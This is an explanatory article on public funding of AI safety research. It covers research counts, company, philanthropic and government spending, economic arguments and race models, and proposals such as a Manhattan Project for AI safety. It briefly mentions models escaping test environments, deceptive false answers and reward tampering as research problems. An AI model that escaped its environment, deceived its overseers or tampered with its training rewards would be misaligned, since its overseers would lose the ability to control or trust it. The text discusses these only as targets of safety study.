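# Public funding of AI safety research: the case for it, the sums proposed and national programmes, including the UAE's

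## What AI safety research is and who pays for it

AI safety research is meant to stop artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. The harm might come from misuse, malfunctions or systems that pursue aims nobody intended. AI companies, philanthropic foundations and governments all pay for this work. Most of these governments started only in 2023 or later, and many researchers and policy groups now want governments to pay far more.

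AI safety research has no clear boundaries. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, describes it as research "to identify, prevent, and mitigate unintended behavior in AI systems". Read strictly, that excludes research on systems that do exactly what a criminal asks, which many people in the field would want to include. CSET's data project, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), had to write its own definition before it could count anything. ETO's *How we define AI safety* explains that the field has no authoritative journal and no single category in the main research repositories. Every total for safety research, in papers or in money, therefore depends on the definition used.

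### The main kinds of research

Alignment research tries to make an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. This is hard because a modern AI model learns most of its behaviour in training instead of following written rules that people could check. The largest recent grant for alignment went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder (until recently called Open Philanthropy), gave it $160 million in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls this the funder's largest AI safety grant to date.

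Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model, so that people can explain and check its behaviour. In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published work on "circuit tracing", which follows the intermediate steps between a question and Claude's answer. The researchers found that Claude has a conceptual space shared across languages. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* lists this result next to a less encouraging development from the same month, Google DeepMind's decision to give lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for picking single concepts out of a network. Researchers still disagree about how much interpretability will deliver.

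Evaluation means testing a model, often before release, to see what it can do and how it behaves. Epoch AI, a research group, builds benchmarks (fixed sets of problems for comparing models) and gathers public data on AI progress. Coefficient Giving renewed its support for Epoch AI in 2026 with $68 million over three years. Without evaluation, developers and regulators have little idea which dangers are real yet, though evaluation does not make a model safer by itself.

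AI security covers the protection of AI systems from attack, and of society from attacks made with AI. One project in this field is a prize of $5 million to $20 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaker set up in 2019 by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the charitable funding platform Manifund, the money will go to whoever starts inspections in which leading AI companies examine one another, under independent supervision, for leaks and for models that could get out of their test environments. A model that gets out is a security breach and may well be an alignment failure too, so whether the project counts as security or safety depends partly on who is describing it.

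### How much of AI research concerns safety

The most recent count of AI safety papers, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It used a large language model to check the title and abstract of every paper they accepted from 2019 through 2026. The model classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as safety papers. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

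ETO's count is older and much broader. *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. ETO trained a machine learning model to recognise articles that fit its deliberately broad definition, then ran it over hundreds of millions of publications. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, mentions clusters of work on algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). The count leaves out articles published only in Chinese, and ETO warns that its model sometimes includes papers that do not belong. About 30% of the safety articles had American authors, 18% European and 12% Chinese.

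The two counts differ on how much safety's share of AI research has grown. ETO found that the number of safety articles grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, but their share of all AI articles stayed near 2% because the rest of AI research was also growing quickly. At the conferences, the share rose about 25-fold. Part of the gap must come from the years and papers covered, since ETO's data stop in 2023 and include far more than three elite venues. The conference classifier probably also used a narrower definition of safety, given how low its figure for 2019 is. On either count, less than a tenth of AI papers are about safety.

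Both percentages are poor measures of spending. A theoretical paper may cost little more than its author's salary, while an experiment on a large model can use a lot of compute, the computing power needed to train, run and study AI. Much of the work companies do is also never written up as a paper.

### What companies spend

The best recent measurement of how much a company devotes to safety is in compute rather than dollars. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) describes how the company divides its resources. Safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

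Anthropic regards the figure as conservative. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains that the company left out work that improves both a model's abilities and its safety, as well as the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous uses. Safety research also tends to need less compute than training a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), so 6% of compute could correspond to a larger share of staff or salaries.

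The figure covers only one week at one company, which did the measuring itself. Anthropic calls the method a prototype and says that comparisons between companies would need common rules and independent checks. Because the company has built much of its reputation on safety, its share may be above the industry's average, though nothing published settles this. The figure cannot be scaled up to a total for the industry.

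Other ways of estimating company spending are weaker. The opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) used a rough staffing estimate to suggest that everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tried to infer safety's share of company research from what companies publish. A commenter objected that the leading companies rarely publish research that would help others build more capable models, while many readily publish safety work. If so, the method overstates safety's share.

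Companies also support outside researchers. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed compute that it values at $250 million, over five years, to research in the United Kingdom on the safety and security of AI agents. Mercor, which sells AI training data, announced a $5 million fund in September. The AI Safety Fund, a joint effort of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, began in 2023 with a little over $10 million. Manifund reports that it now seems to be winding down.

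### What philanthropy spends

Philanthropy is the easiest of the three to add up because many foundations publish their grants. Manifund's digest, last updated on 1 November 2026, lists what each major funder gave to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The digest gives no total, but its rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
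|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| Sum of the rows | 566 | 1,852 |

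The total for 2026 is less reliable than the total for 2025. Manifund describes many of its numbers as best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in the company OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list of recipients. Its resilience programme also covers biological threats and the effects of AI on young people, which a strict count of safety research would exclude.

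Even the largest and best-documented row depends on how the grants are counted. Manifund reached a total of $409 million for 2025 by adding up two of Coefficient Giving's funds in the public grants database. Coefficient Giving puts its own commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) at $351 million for that year, up from $168 million in 2024, and says it is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. Some of these commitments run for years, so $1 billion committed in 2026 means a good deal less than $1 billion spent that year. The $68 million for Epoch AI covers three years, and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, covers two.

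SFF's row has a similar problem. Manifund counts all $35 million of SFF's 2025 giving as AI safety, whereas *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, based on a review of each recipient, puts about 86% of the money under AI. The difference is only about $5 million here, but counting all of a larger funder's giving this way would matter more.

The table does reliably show how few people provide the money. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and a little over half of the 2026 total, and most of its funds come from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz is also funding nearly half of SFF's main 2026 round, and Tallinn is funding the rest. Research groups therefore rely on the same few sources. When the nonprofit FAR.AI raised over $30 million in 2025, its main supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, according to *FAR.AI Secures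 Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

Philanthropic funding may grow. Coefficient Giving says it is planning for a possible wave of new donors, without knowing how large it would be or how soon it would come. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, PierreChuzeville (2026) uses another writer's estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year in potential philanthropic spending of all kinds to model how much would reach AI safety once donors have turned shares into cash and chosen their causes. The model describes a scenario, and no government could safely budget around it.

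### What governments spend

Governments had long funded some of this research through ordinary science grants, but AI safety became a policy of its own in November 2023, when the British government hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Around the time of the summit, the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI and does or funds research on its risks.

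Others followed, and after a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco that November and launched a network. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the members promise to cooperate on research and testing but commit no money. In 2025, as *A genealogy of AI safety* notes, both founding institutes dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute, and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI).

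There seems to be no tally of government funding like Manifund's, so the best available evidence comes from individual programmes. The think tank IFP puts the operating budget of US CAISI at $15 million. Coefficient Giving committed more than twenty times that in August 2026 alone. Britain spends considerably more on its institute, which also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million. That fund combines public money with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropies, so counting all of it as government spending would count some private money twice.

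Public funding for AI in general is much larger than public funding for AI safety, and the two are easy to confuse. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* puts British public commitments in AI contracts at about $454 million in 2024, the latest year it covers, but that figure includes contracts for AI of every sort.

AI Forge, an American programme, shows why even careful totals of AI safety funding differ. It pays university teams about $1.5 million each for one year to work on interpretability, robustness, assurance and control (keeping a model in check even if its aims are wrong). The money comes through DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic science. Both work on the programme with US CAISI. If a university won an award to study what goes on inside a language model, an analyst of defence budgets could count the $1.5 million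 as security research, an analyst of science budgets could count it as ordinary computer science, and someone tracking AI safety would count it too. Manifund mentions AI Forge but leaves it out of its table.

Estimates of safety funding can differ several-fold depending on which research counts as safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, an analysis of NSF's AI funding, put robustness at about 6% a year, interpretability and fairness at about 2% each, and privacy-preserving methods at about 5%. The safety share is therefore about 2% if only interpretability counts, and about 15% if all four areas count and no grant falls into two of them.

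## Whether the state should pay

Safety research gets a small share of the money in AI, but that alone does not justify more government funding. Companies and philanthropists already fund the field, so advocates of public money have to explain why these funders leave valuable research undone, and why grants would work better than a law requiring companies to do it themselves. Advocates mostly rely on four arguments. The first, that safety knowledge is a public good, supports research grants. The second, that research should be independent of developers, mostly supports testing and legal rights of access. The other two, which concern scarce equipment at universities and national security, support grants only for some kinds of research.

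### Safety knowledge as a public good

A public good is something that everyone can use once it exists, so private buyers pay for too little of it. Applied to safety research, the argument runs:

1. When a company finds a way to make AI safer and the method becomes known, its rivals can use it without sharing the cost.
2. When an AI system causes serious harm, much of the loss falls on people who are neither the company's owners nor its customers.
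3. Companies spend on research only as far as they expect to gain from it.
4. Companies therefore spend less on safety research than would be best for society, and governments should make up the difference.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that ideas spread between firms more easily than physical assets do, and that exploratory research has large up-front costs. Economists use the same two facts to justify public research grants in general. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, does not think they justify funding all safety research, because much of it makes small improvements to established techniques, which companies have good reason to finance themselves. The case for public funding is stronger for young fields, such as methods for controlling a model that might be untrustworthy, which by Trout's count was less than a year old.

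The harm to outsiders includes harm to competitors. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, the public and regulators turned against the whole nuclear industry in each country, so careful operators suffered for an accident at someone else's plant. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this with three competing laboratories. Each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because a catastrophe would also destroy its rivals' businesses. Each ignores losses to everyone outside the industry.

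These premises support different policies. If rivals can use what a company learns, the company will spend too little on research even if it has to pay for all the damage from an accident. A grant addresses that directly. If the problem is that outsiders bear the damage, a government could make the company bear it through fines, liability or minimum standards, without funding any research.

Sceptics reply that the market already rewards safe products. Language models still make things up, and Trout notes that this unreliability slows their adoption in areas like core financial services. Companies have strong reasons to work on the problem because solving it would win them customers.

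Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, supports part of this reply with a mathematical model. In the model, one AI company sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. An agency loses money when the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancellations, so it pays for extra safety training. Competition pushes the agencies to spend more on this training than would maximise the industry's total profit.

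The AI company has weaker incentives because its safety training helps every agency, but it recovers only part of the benefit when it bargains over fees. Tsoy's formulas imply that the company gathers about a quarter as much safety data as would be best for the industry if the agencies pay by subscription and do some training of their own, both sides have equal bargaining power, and the value of the company's safety data to the agencies grows with the square root of its quantity. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, so the shortfall appears even for everyday failures, where customers do care about safety.

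The market rewards companies even less for preventing catastrophes. A company that lowers the chance of a rare disaster can't easily prove it to customers, and a startup that has to raise money every year may not survive long enough to benefit. Liability has limits too. Trout took $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, and judged that damages on that scale would bankrupt many AI startups, though not Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft. The largest startups have become much richer since those mid-2025 figures, so Trout's conclusion now applies only to the smaller ones. But even the richest company could not compensate the victims of the worst disasters that researchers worry about, and some of those disasters would leave no one alive to bring a claim.

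The evidence that companies underinvest is mostly indirect. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, drew on economic theory and studies of other industries, and acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in AI were lacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly argues that companies have less reason to pay for research that would reduce harms when those harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted society to give safety research higher priority. Fewer answered "much more" when the question listed biased AI among its examples of safety problems, and Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. The survey is modest support, however, because researchers often favour more research.

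The public-good argument is still the best of the four for research grants. It applies most clearly to exploratory work on rare and severe risks, as long as the results are public. But knowledge that spreads between companies also spreads between countries, so a finance ministry could reasonably hope that another country will pay for the research.

### Independence from developers

The argument for independence starts from who holds the evidence:

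1. Governments and the public need to know how dangerous frontier models are.
2. Developers hold most of the evidence, and they benefit when the answer is reassuring.
3. Researchers who rely on a developer for money or access may soften their findings, or may lack permission to publish them.
4. Governments should therefore pay for researchers who do not rely on developers.

A recent case tests it well. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, worked at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment,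 though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was quite uncertain and said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because the agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR writes that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic said it redacted the material because it could speed up other AI developers.

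The difference between public and private information mattered in this case. In August Anthropic published a report that described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said it was plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-driven research.

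So a reader who had only the public document would have thought the matter more settled than the evidence justified. That supports the premise that outsiders need to see the evidence for themselves. It is much weaker support for the conclusion that governments should fund them, because METR was not short of money. METR's *Updates* list commitments of around $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026. METR also did not hold back its criticism. Its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

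METR lacked the right to publish, and a larger budget would not have restored any of the redacted text. Anthropic was also able to review and edit METR's September 2026 summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, again under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the company's own standard that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part, but it can do this work only while Anthropic gives it access, which is hard to distinguish from operational dependence.

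Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. This would use legal power and cost almost nothing. Officials could also read the hidden material in confidence, whereas forcing the company to publish it might speed up the race if it could help rivals build more capable models.

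Advocates of public money can reasonably reply that many research groups would lose funding at once if Coefficient Giving alone changed its mind. Officials who obtain confidential evidence also need colleagues who can understand it, and such people are expensive. But a government that wants its own country's AI companies to win is not neutral. The Anthropic case strongly supports rights of access and expert testers inside the state, but only weakly supports research grants.

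### Compute and access for academics

Some safety experiments need a frontier model, a lot of compute, or both. Universities have little access to either, and companies have no commercial reason to run many of these experiments. If the results are worth having, somebody else must supply the equipment, as governments already do for telescopes and particle accelerators.

*We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Hammond, 2023) argued for a large government project on the grounds that the lack of opportunities in alignment and interpretability research was "a classic public goods problem". Companies kept experiments on large, unrestricted models mostly to their own staff, and they hesitated to spend millions training models that they could not sell. The companion piece, *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), from the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), gives the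 example of a large model built to be easy to interpret. Researchers might learn a lot from such a model even if it performed worse, but no company was racing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one.

Private donors could fill this gap without the state. Nvidia has already promised compute to researchers in Britain, and academics can do a lot with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Both facts weaken the case for state funding, and Hammond's evidence dates from the time of GPT-4. Neither piece measures how much research the shortage prevented. But donated compute comes from companies with a stake in the results, and they can stop giving it.

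The argument also conflates a shortage of compute with a shortage of access to models. Public money can fix the first, because anyone with a budget can rent chips, but not the second. For the tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR its scores on 212 benchmarks, an interview with a member of staff, and ten business days of use with the model's reasoning visible. A university could not have bought the internal scores or the interview with a grant. Governments that want academics to study the most capable closed models need agreements or laws as well as money. Public compute should be enough for research that scientists can do on open models or models they train themselves.

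### National security and competitiveness

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of economic and strategic importance. If armies and hospitals cannot trust AI, they will use it less or regret using it, so safer models may also be more useful. Self-driving cars are the usual example, since few people would buy one that drove fast but crashed. A country that leads in safety science could therefore gain in both security and wealth.

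If safer models are more useful, though, companies will profit from making them wherever customers can see the difference in safety, and there the competitiveness argument weakens the case for subsidy. A government that subsidised work to reduce made-up answers, for instance, would largely be paying companies to do what they already want to do.

Advocates can answer that some security research has no customers. The Foundation for American Innovation piece gives the example of deliberately training a model to behave badly to study how it fails. It calls this too risky for a private company and proposes isolated government data centres for the most dangerous experiments. Defence ministries also have needs that few commercial buyers share, and they routinely pay for research to meet them. This argument supports public funding for a fairly narrow set of projects, many of which would count as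 AI security.

A government that funds safety research for both security and competitiveness will also eventually have to decide whether to publish it, because the two aims conflict once the research is complete. An accident with a foreign model could hurt a country as much as an accident with one of its own, which is a security reason to give safety methods away. But doing so would end any economic advantage, which lasts only while rivals lack the method.

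### Whether safety research speeds up AI

A subsidy could do harm even if companies underinvest in safety research. For example, safety methods might make AI more capable or more profitable, which would attract investment and bring dangerous systems sooner.

The historical example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that score well. Alignment researchers helped develop the technique in 2017 to teach goals that nobody could write down as a formula. It also made language models far better at following instructions, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Trout writes that companies have refined RLHF extensively, and that it and its descendants are central to today's frontier systems.

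This shows that the spillover is real but not how large it was, because companies wanted models that follow instructions anyway and might have found another way to build them. RLHF also suggests that subsidies are least useful for safety techniques that improve the product. Companies will pay to develop those themselves, so public funding adds little research and makes the state partly responsible for any speed-up.

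The overlap between safety and capability goes well beyond RLHF. Anthropic excluded work that served both purposes from its estimate of safety compute, which it would not have needed to do if such work were rare. Even evaluation may advance capabilities, since Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment on the grounds that it could accelerate competitors. A public funder can reduce the overlap by favouring research that reveals danger without improving the model, such as tests for hidden aims. Some overlap will remain, because understanding how a model fails also helps people learn how to improve it.

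### Whether cheaper safety leads to more risk

Better safety research may lead AI developers to take more risks, just as better brakes may lead drivers to go faster. Developers have an additional reason to do this because they are racing one another. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study the closely related question of how safety changes when a government or a supplier changes the price of compute.

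In their model each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Two formulas describe what the compute produces:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

odds of safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is at safety and at performance. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with more compute. The exponent θ measures the "safety tax". When θ is high, a more capable system is much harder to make safe. A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance. The winner collects a prize if there is no disaster, and every developer suffers a loss if there is one. Jensen and colleagues use a computer to find the equilibrium, where no developer could do better by changing only its own spending.

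For two identical developers, cheaper compute makes the world less safe if and only if θ is greater than α divided by β. For example, suppose α and β are both one half, θ is 2, and a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, or odds of 9 to 1. If cheaper compute leads the developer to double its spending on both safety and performance, the extra safety work multiplies the odds by about 1.4, but the extra performance divides them by 2. The odds fall to about 6.4 to 1, a chance of 86%. If θ is only one half, the same doubling raises the chance to about 91%. The effect of cheaper compute therefore depends on whether safety gets harder faster than extra compute makes it easier, and nobody knows the real value of θ.

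The effect of subsidising a single developer depends on the size of the subsidy. A very large subsidy can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because rivals become practically unable to compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A small one may do harm, because the race continues and one developer has more compute to use for performance. Jensen and colleagues also consider which developer to support, in an example where one is twice as productive as its rival and the subsidy halves the price of compute. They find that it is best to subsidise the stronger developer if the safety tax is moderately high, and neither if it is very high.

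Subsidising the more cautious developer is not reliably safer either. It works if only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival believes that safety is trivially easy. If the developers disagree about how bad a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the less cautious one, because it would cut more corners to catch up if it fell behind.

An experiment with human players fits this mechanism. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. Choices in a game are very different from a company board's decisions, but the result makes it harder to dismiss the mechanism as a product of the equations.

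Jensen and colleagues verified their claims by computer at a limited set of test points and did not prove them in general. The developers in their model also choose only once and cannot enter or leave the race. A bigger limitation for research funding is that the model's subsidy lowers the price of all compute, including compute used for performance, so it resembles cheap public computing for AI companies. A grant for safety research is more like an increase in A, which makes safety easier to produce.

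Modeling Cooperation, a group that studies AI competition, turned a 2022 model by Robert Trager and colleagues into a web app. In the model, everyone learns a cheaper way to make AI safe. Developers can keep their systems as capable as before and gain the extra safety, or they can build more capable but riskier systems to outcompete their rivals. This competition can cancel the whole safety benefit. It can even raise total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that the group considers highly unlikely to hold in practice. The model implies that small safety advances help most when companies care least about safety, because those companies are already building the most capable systems they can and have no room to respond by taking more risk.

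Gan's model estimates how much of the benefit of safety research is lost when laboratories respond by racing faster. It covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe. Safety research that is 25% more productive would lower that chance to 63% if the laboratories kept the same pace. In the model they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements that Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction.

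On these figures, safety research is still well worth having, but it achieves much less than a limit on speed would. When every laboratory raises its safety work from 5% to 25% of compute, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. A common limit on capability research, with safety work still at 5%, lengthens the period from 18 months to 69 and lowers the chance to about 6%. The sizes of these effects are illustrative, because the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. Risk compensation is therefore a reason to combine research funding with rules on development. It would be a reason to stop funding only if it cancelled nearly all the benefit of the research, which happens in special cases of these models.

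### Making companies pay instead

AI companies create the risk and collect the profits, so taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should pay for safety research. A government could set minimum standards, fine companies for accidents or make them insure against disasters, and leave them to fund the research they need to comply.

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level for the AI company, or for the businesses that use its AI, never lowers investment in safety and raises it if the standard is strict enough. Fines also raise it. Both policies cost the government little but reduce profits, and a very strict standard could drive the AI company out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, at public expense. Jensen and colleagues cite a similar comparison by Han and colleagues (2021), in which taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development could each reduce risk, but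 only the taxes could go too far and suppress useful innovation.

These comparisons assume that the government can tell how safe a model is. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and an audit that works, but auditing is much harder in practice. METR's May review found that a survey of model use, which Anthropic had relied on in part, provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. If a careful company with full access to its own systems has trouble measuring risk, a regulator will too. Better tests would help every regulator and every honest developer, but no single company has much reason to develop them for the whole industry. Regulation therefore needs some publicly funded research before it can work.

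Voluntary rules are even weaker. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight but has no penalties. Gan points out that it also doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, so each one still gains as much from speeding up as before.

Compulsory insurance is the most interesting alternative because it could pay for research as well as discourage carelessness. Trout proposes that governments require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual would have a financial incentive to prevent disasters and would cover the main developers, so it could fund safety research without competitors benefiting for free. But even Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance, does not expect insurers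 to fund speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to their customers' existing products, and calls public grants essential for exploratory research.

A government can choose that research without charging general taxpayers for it. Tsoy suggests that taxes on the industry could finance part of a safety subsidy. Trout suggests that the state could insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers, charge them according to their risk, and spend the premiums on safety. Either scheme would make the companies that create the risk pay for research that none of them would fund alone. Foreign rivals could still use the published results for free, so the companies that paid would have good reason to lobby for an international version.

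## Who has asked governments for money, and for how much

Since 2023, scientists, think tanks, four US senators and more than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked governments to do more about AI or its risks. Few specified an amount. Those who proposed an annual budget asked for between $40 million and $32 billion, and the $32 billion was for all kinds of AI research.

### Manhattan Projects for AI safety

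In May 2023 Samuel Hammond asked the US government to put "several billion dollars" into a Manhattan Project for AI safety, after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Hammond's piece for FAI gives the project five functions:

1. Bring together the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules.
2. Build government-owned data centres with no connection to outside networks.
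3. Compel the companies to work together on safety and alignment, and to train and test risky models in secure facilities.
4. Let academics and other outside scientists study the insides of large models.
5. Run a cloud service on which the government can train models for its own use.

Only some of this is safety research. Coordinating the companies would cost little and is closer to regulation than to research. Under Hammond's rules, companies could freely build on existing models, but they would have to disclose their plans and accept audits for models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. They could do the largest training runs only in government data centres. The cloud service is mostly ordinary public computing, which Hammond wanted in order to protect government data and guard against corporate power.

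Hammond arrived at the sum by comparing it with the cost of the original Manhattan Project, which he put at $24 billion in today's money and called "pocket change for the US government", and with the highest estimate for training GPT-4, which he put at $200 million. On those figures, $3 billion would have paid for fifteen training runs on the scale of GPT-4. The comparison shows that the United States could afford such a project but not how much it should spend, since Hammond did not work out how many runs the project needed or what the buildings, electricity and staff would cost.

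Above all, Hammond wanted researchers to learn how models fail years before anyone sold them. To make that possible, the government would train models that companies could not yet afford. But it would then be using public money to build the most capable AI in the world. Hammond accepted that a training run might produce a superintelligence, and preferred to find out under controlled conditions. Anyone who worries that safety research speeds up AI will have trouble counting this as safety spending. The plan also relied on the government outspending the companies, and several billion dollars would no longer be enough.

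In the same month, Salon published a sociologist's call for an international "San Francisco Project" even more ambitious than the original. It could be a single isolated facility, a set of large grants to university laboratories, or cash prizes, "perhaps even a billion-dollar grand prize" for a complete solution to the alignment problem. Unlike Hammond, the sociologist insisted that the project work only on safety, so that it would not add to advances in AI's capabilities. With a prize, the government pays only for success, but the judges would have to recognise a complete solution before anyone had tried it on the systems it was meant for.

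Neither project went ahead. The institute that Washington announced that November, now US CAISI, has an operating budget of about $15 million.

### A third of AI research budgets

Five months after Hammond's proposal, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are pioneers of modern AI, and their 23 co-authors included the economist and psychologist Daniel Kahneman and several leading Chinese researchers. *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

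The money would go to two groups of problems. The first group needs breakthroughs before anyone can build reliably safe AI:

- overseeing systems that may produce false but convincing answers
- keeping systems dependable in unfamiliar situations
- interpretability
- reducing bias and reflecting the values of the many populations that AI affects
- failures that researchers have so far seen only in theory or in the laboratory, such as a system taking control of its own training rewards.

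The second group would help governments manage AI that is not reliably safe. It covers tests for dangerous abilities and for alignment, ways to assess risk to society as a whole, and defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological threats and influence operations. Bengio and colleagues suggested that governments use prizes and advance market commitments (promises to buy a product if someone develops it) as well as ordinary grants.

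They gave three main reasons for spending more. Training larger models with more compute can make AI more capable, but it will not solve these safety problems. Few people had worked on the problems, and only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. Finally, preparing too late would do far more harm than preparing too early.

These are good reasons to spend much more than 1% to 3%, but none of them explains why the share should be one-third. Bengio and colleagues said only that this would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", so they based the share on a judgement about balance rather than a list of projects and their costs.

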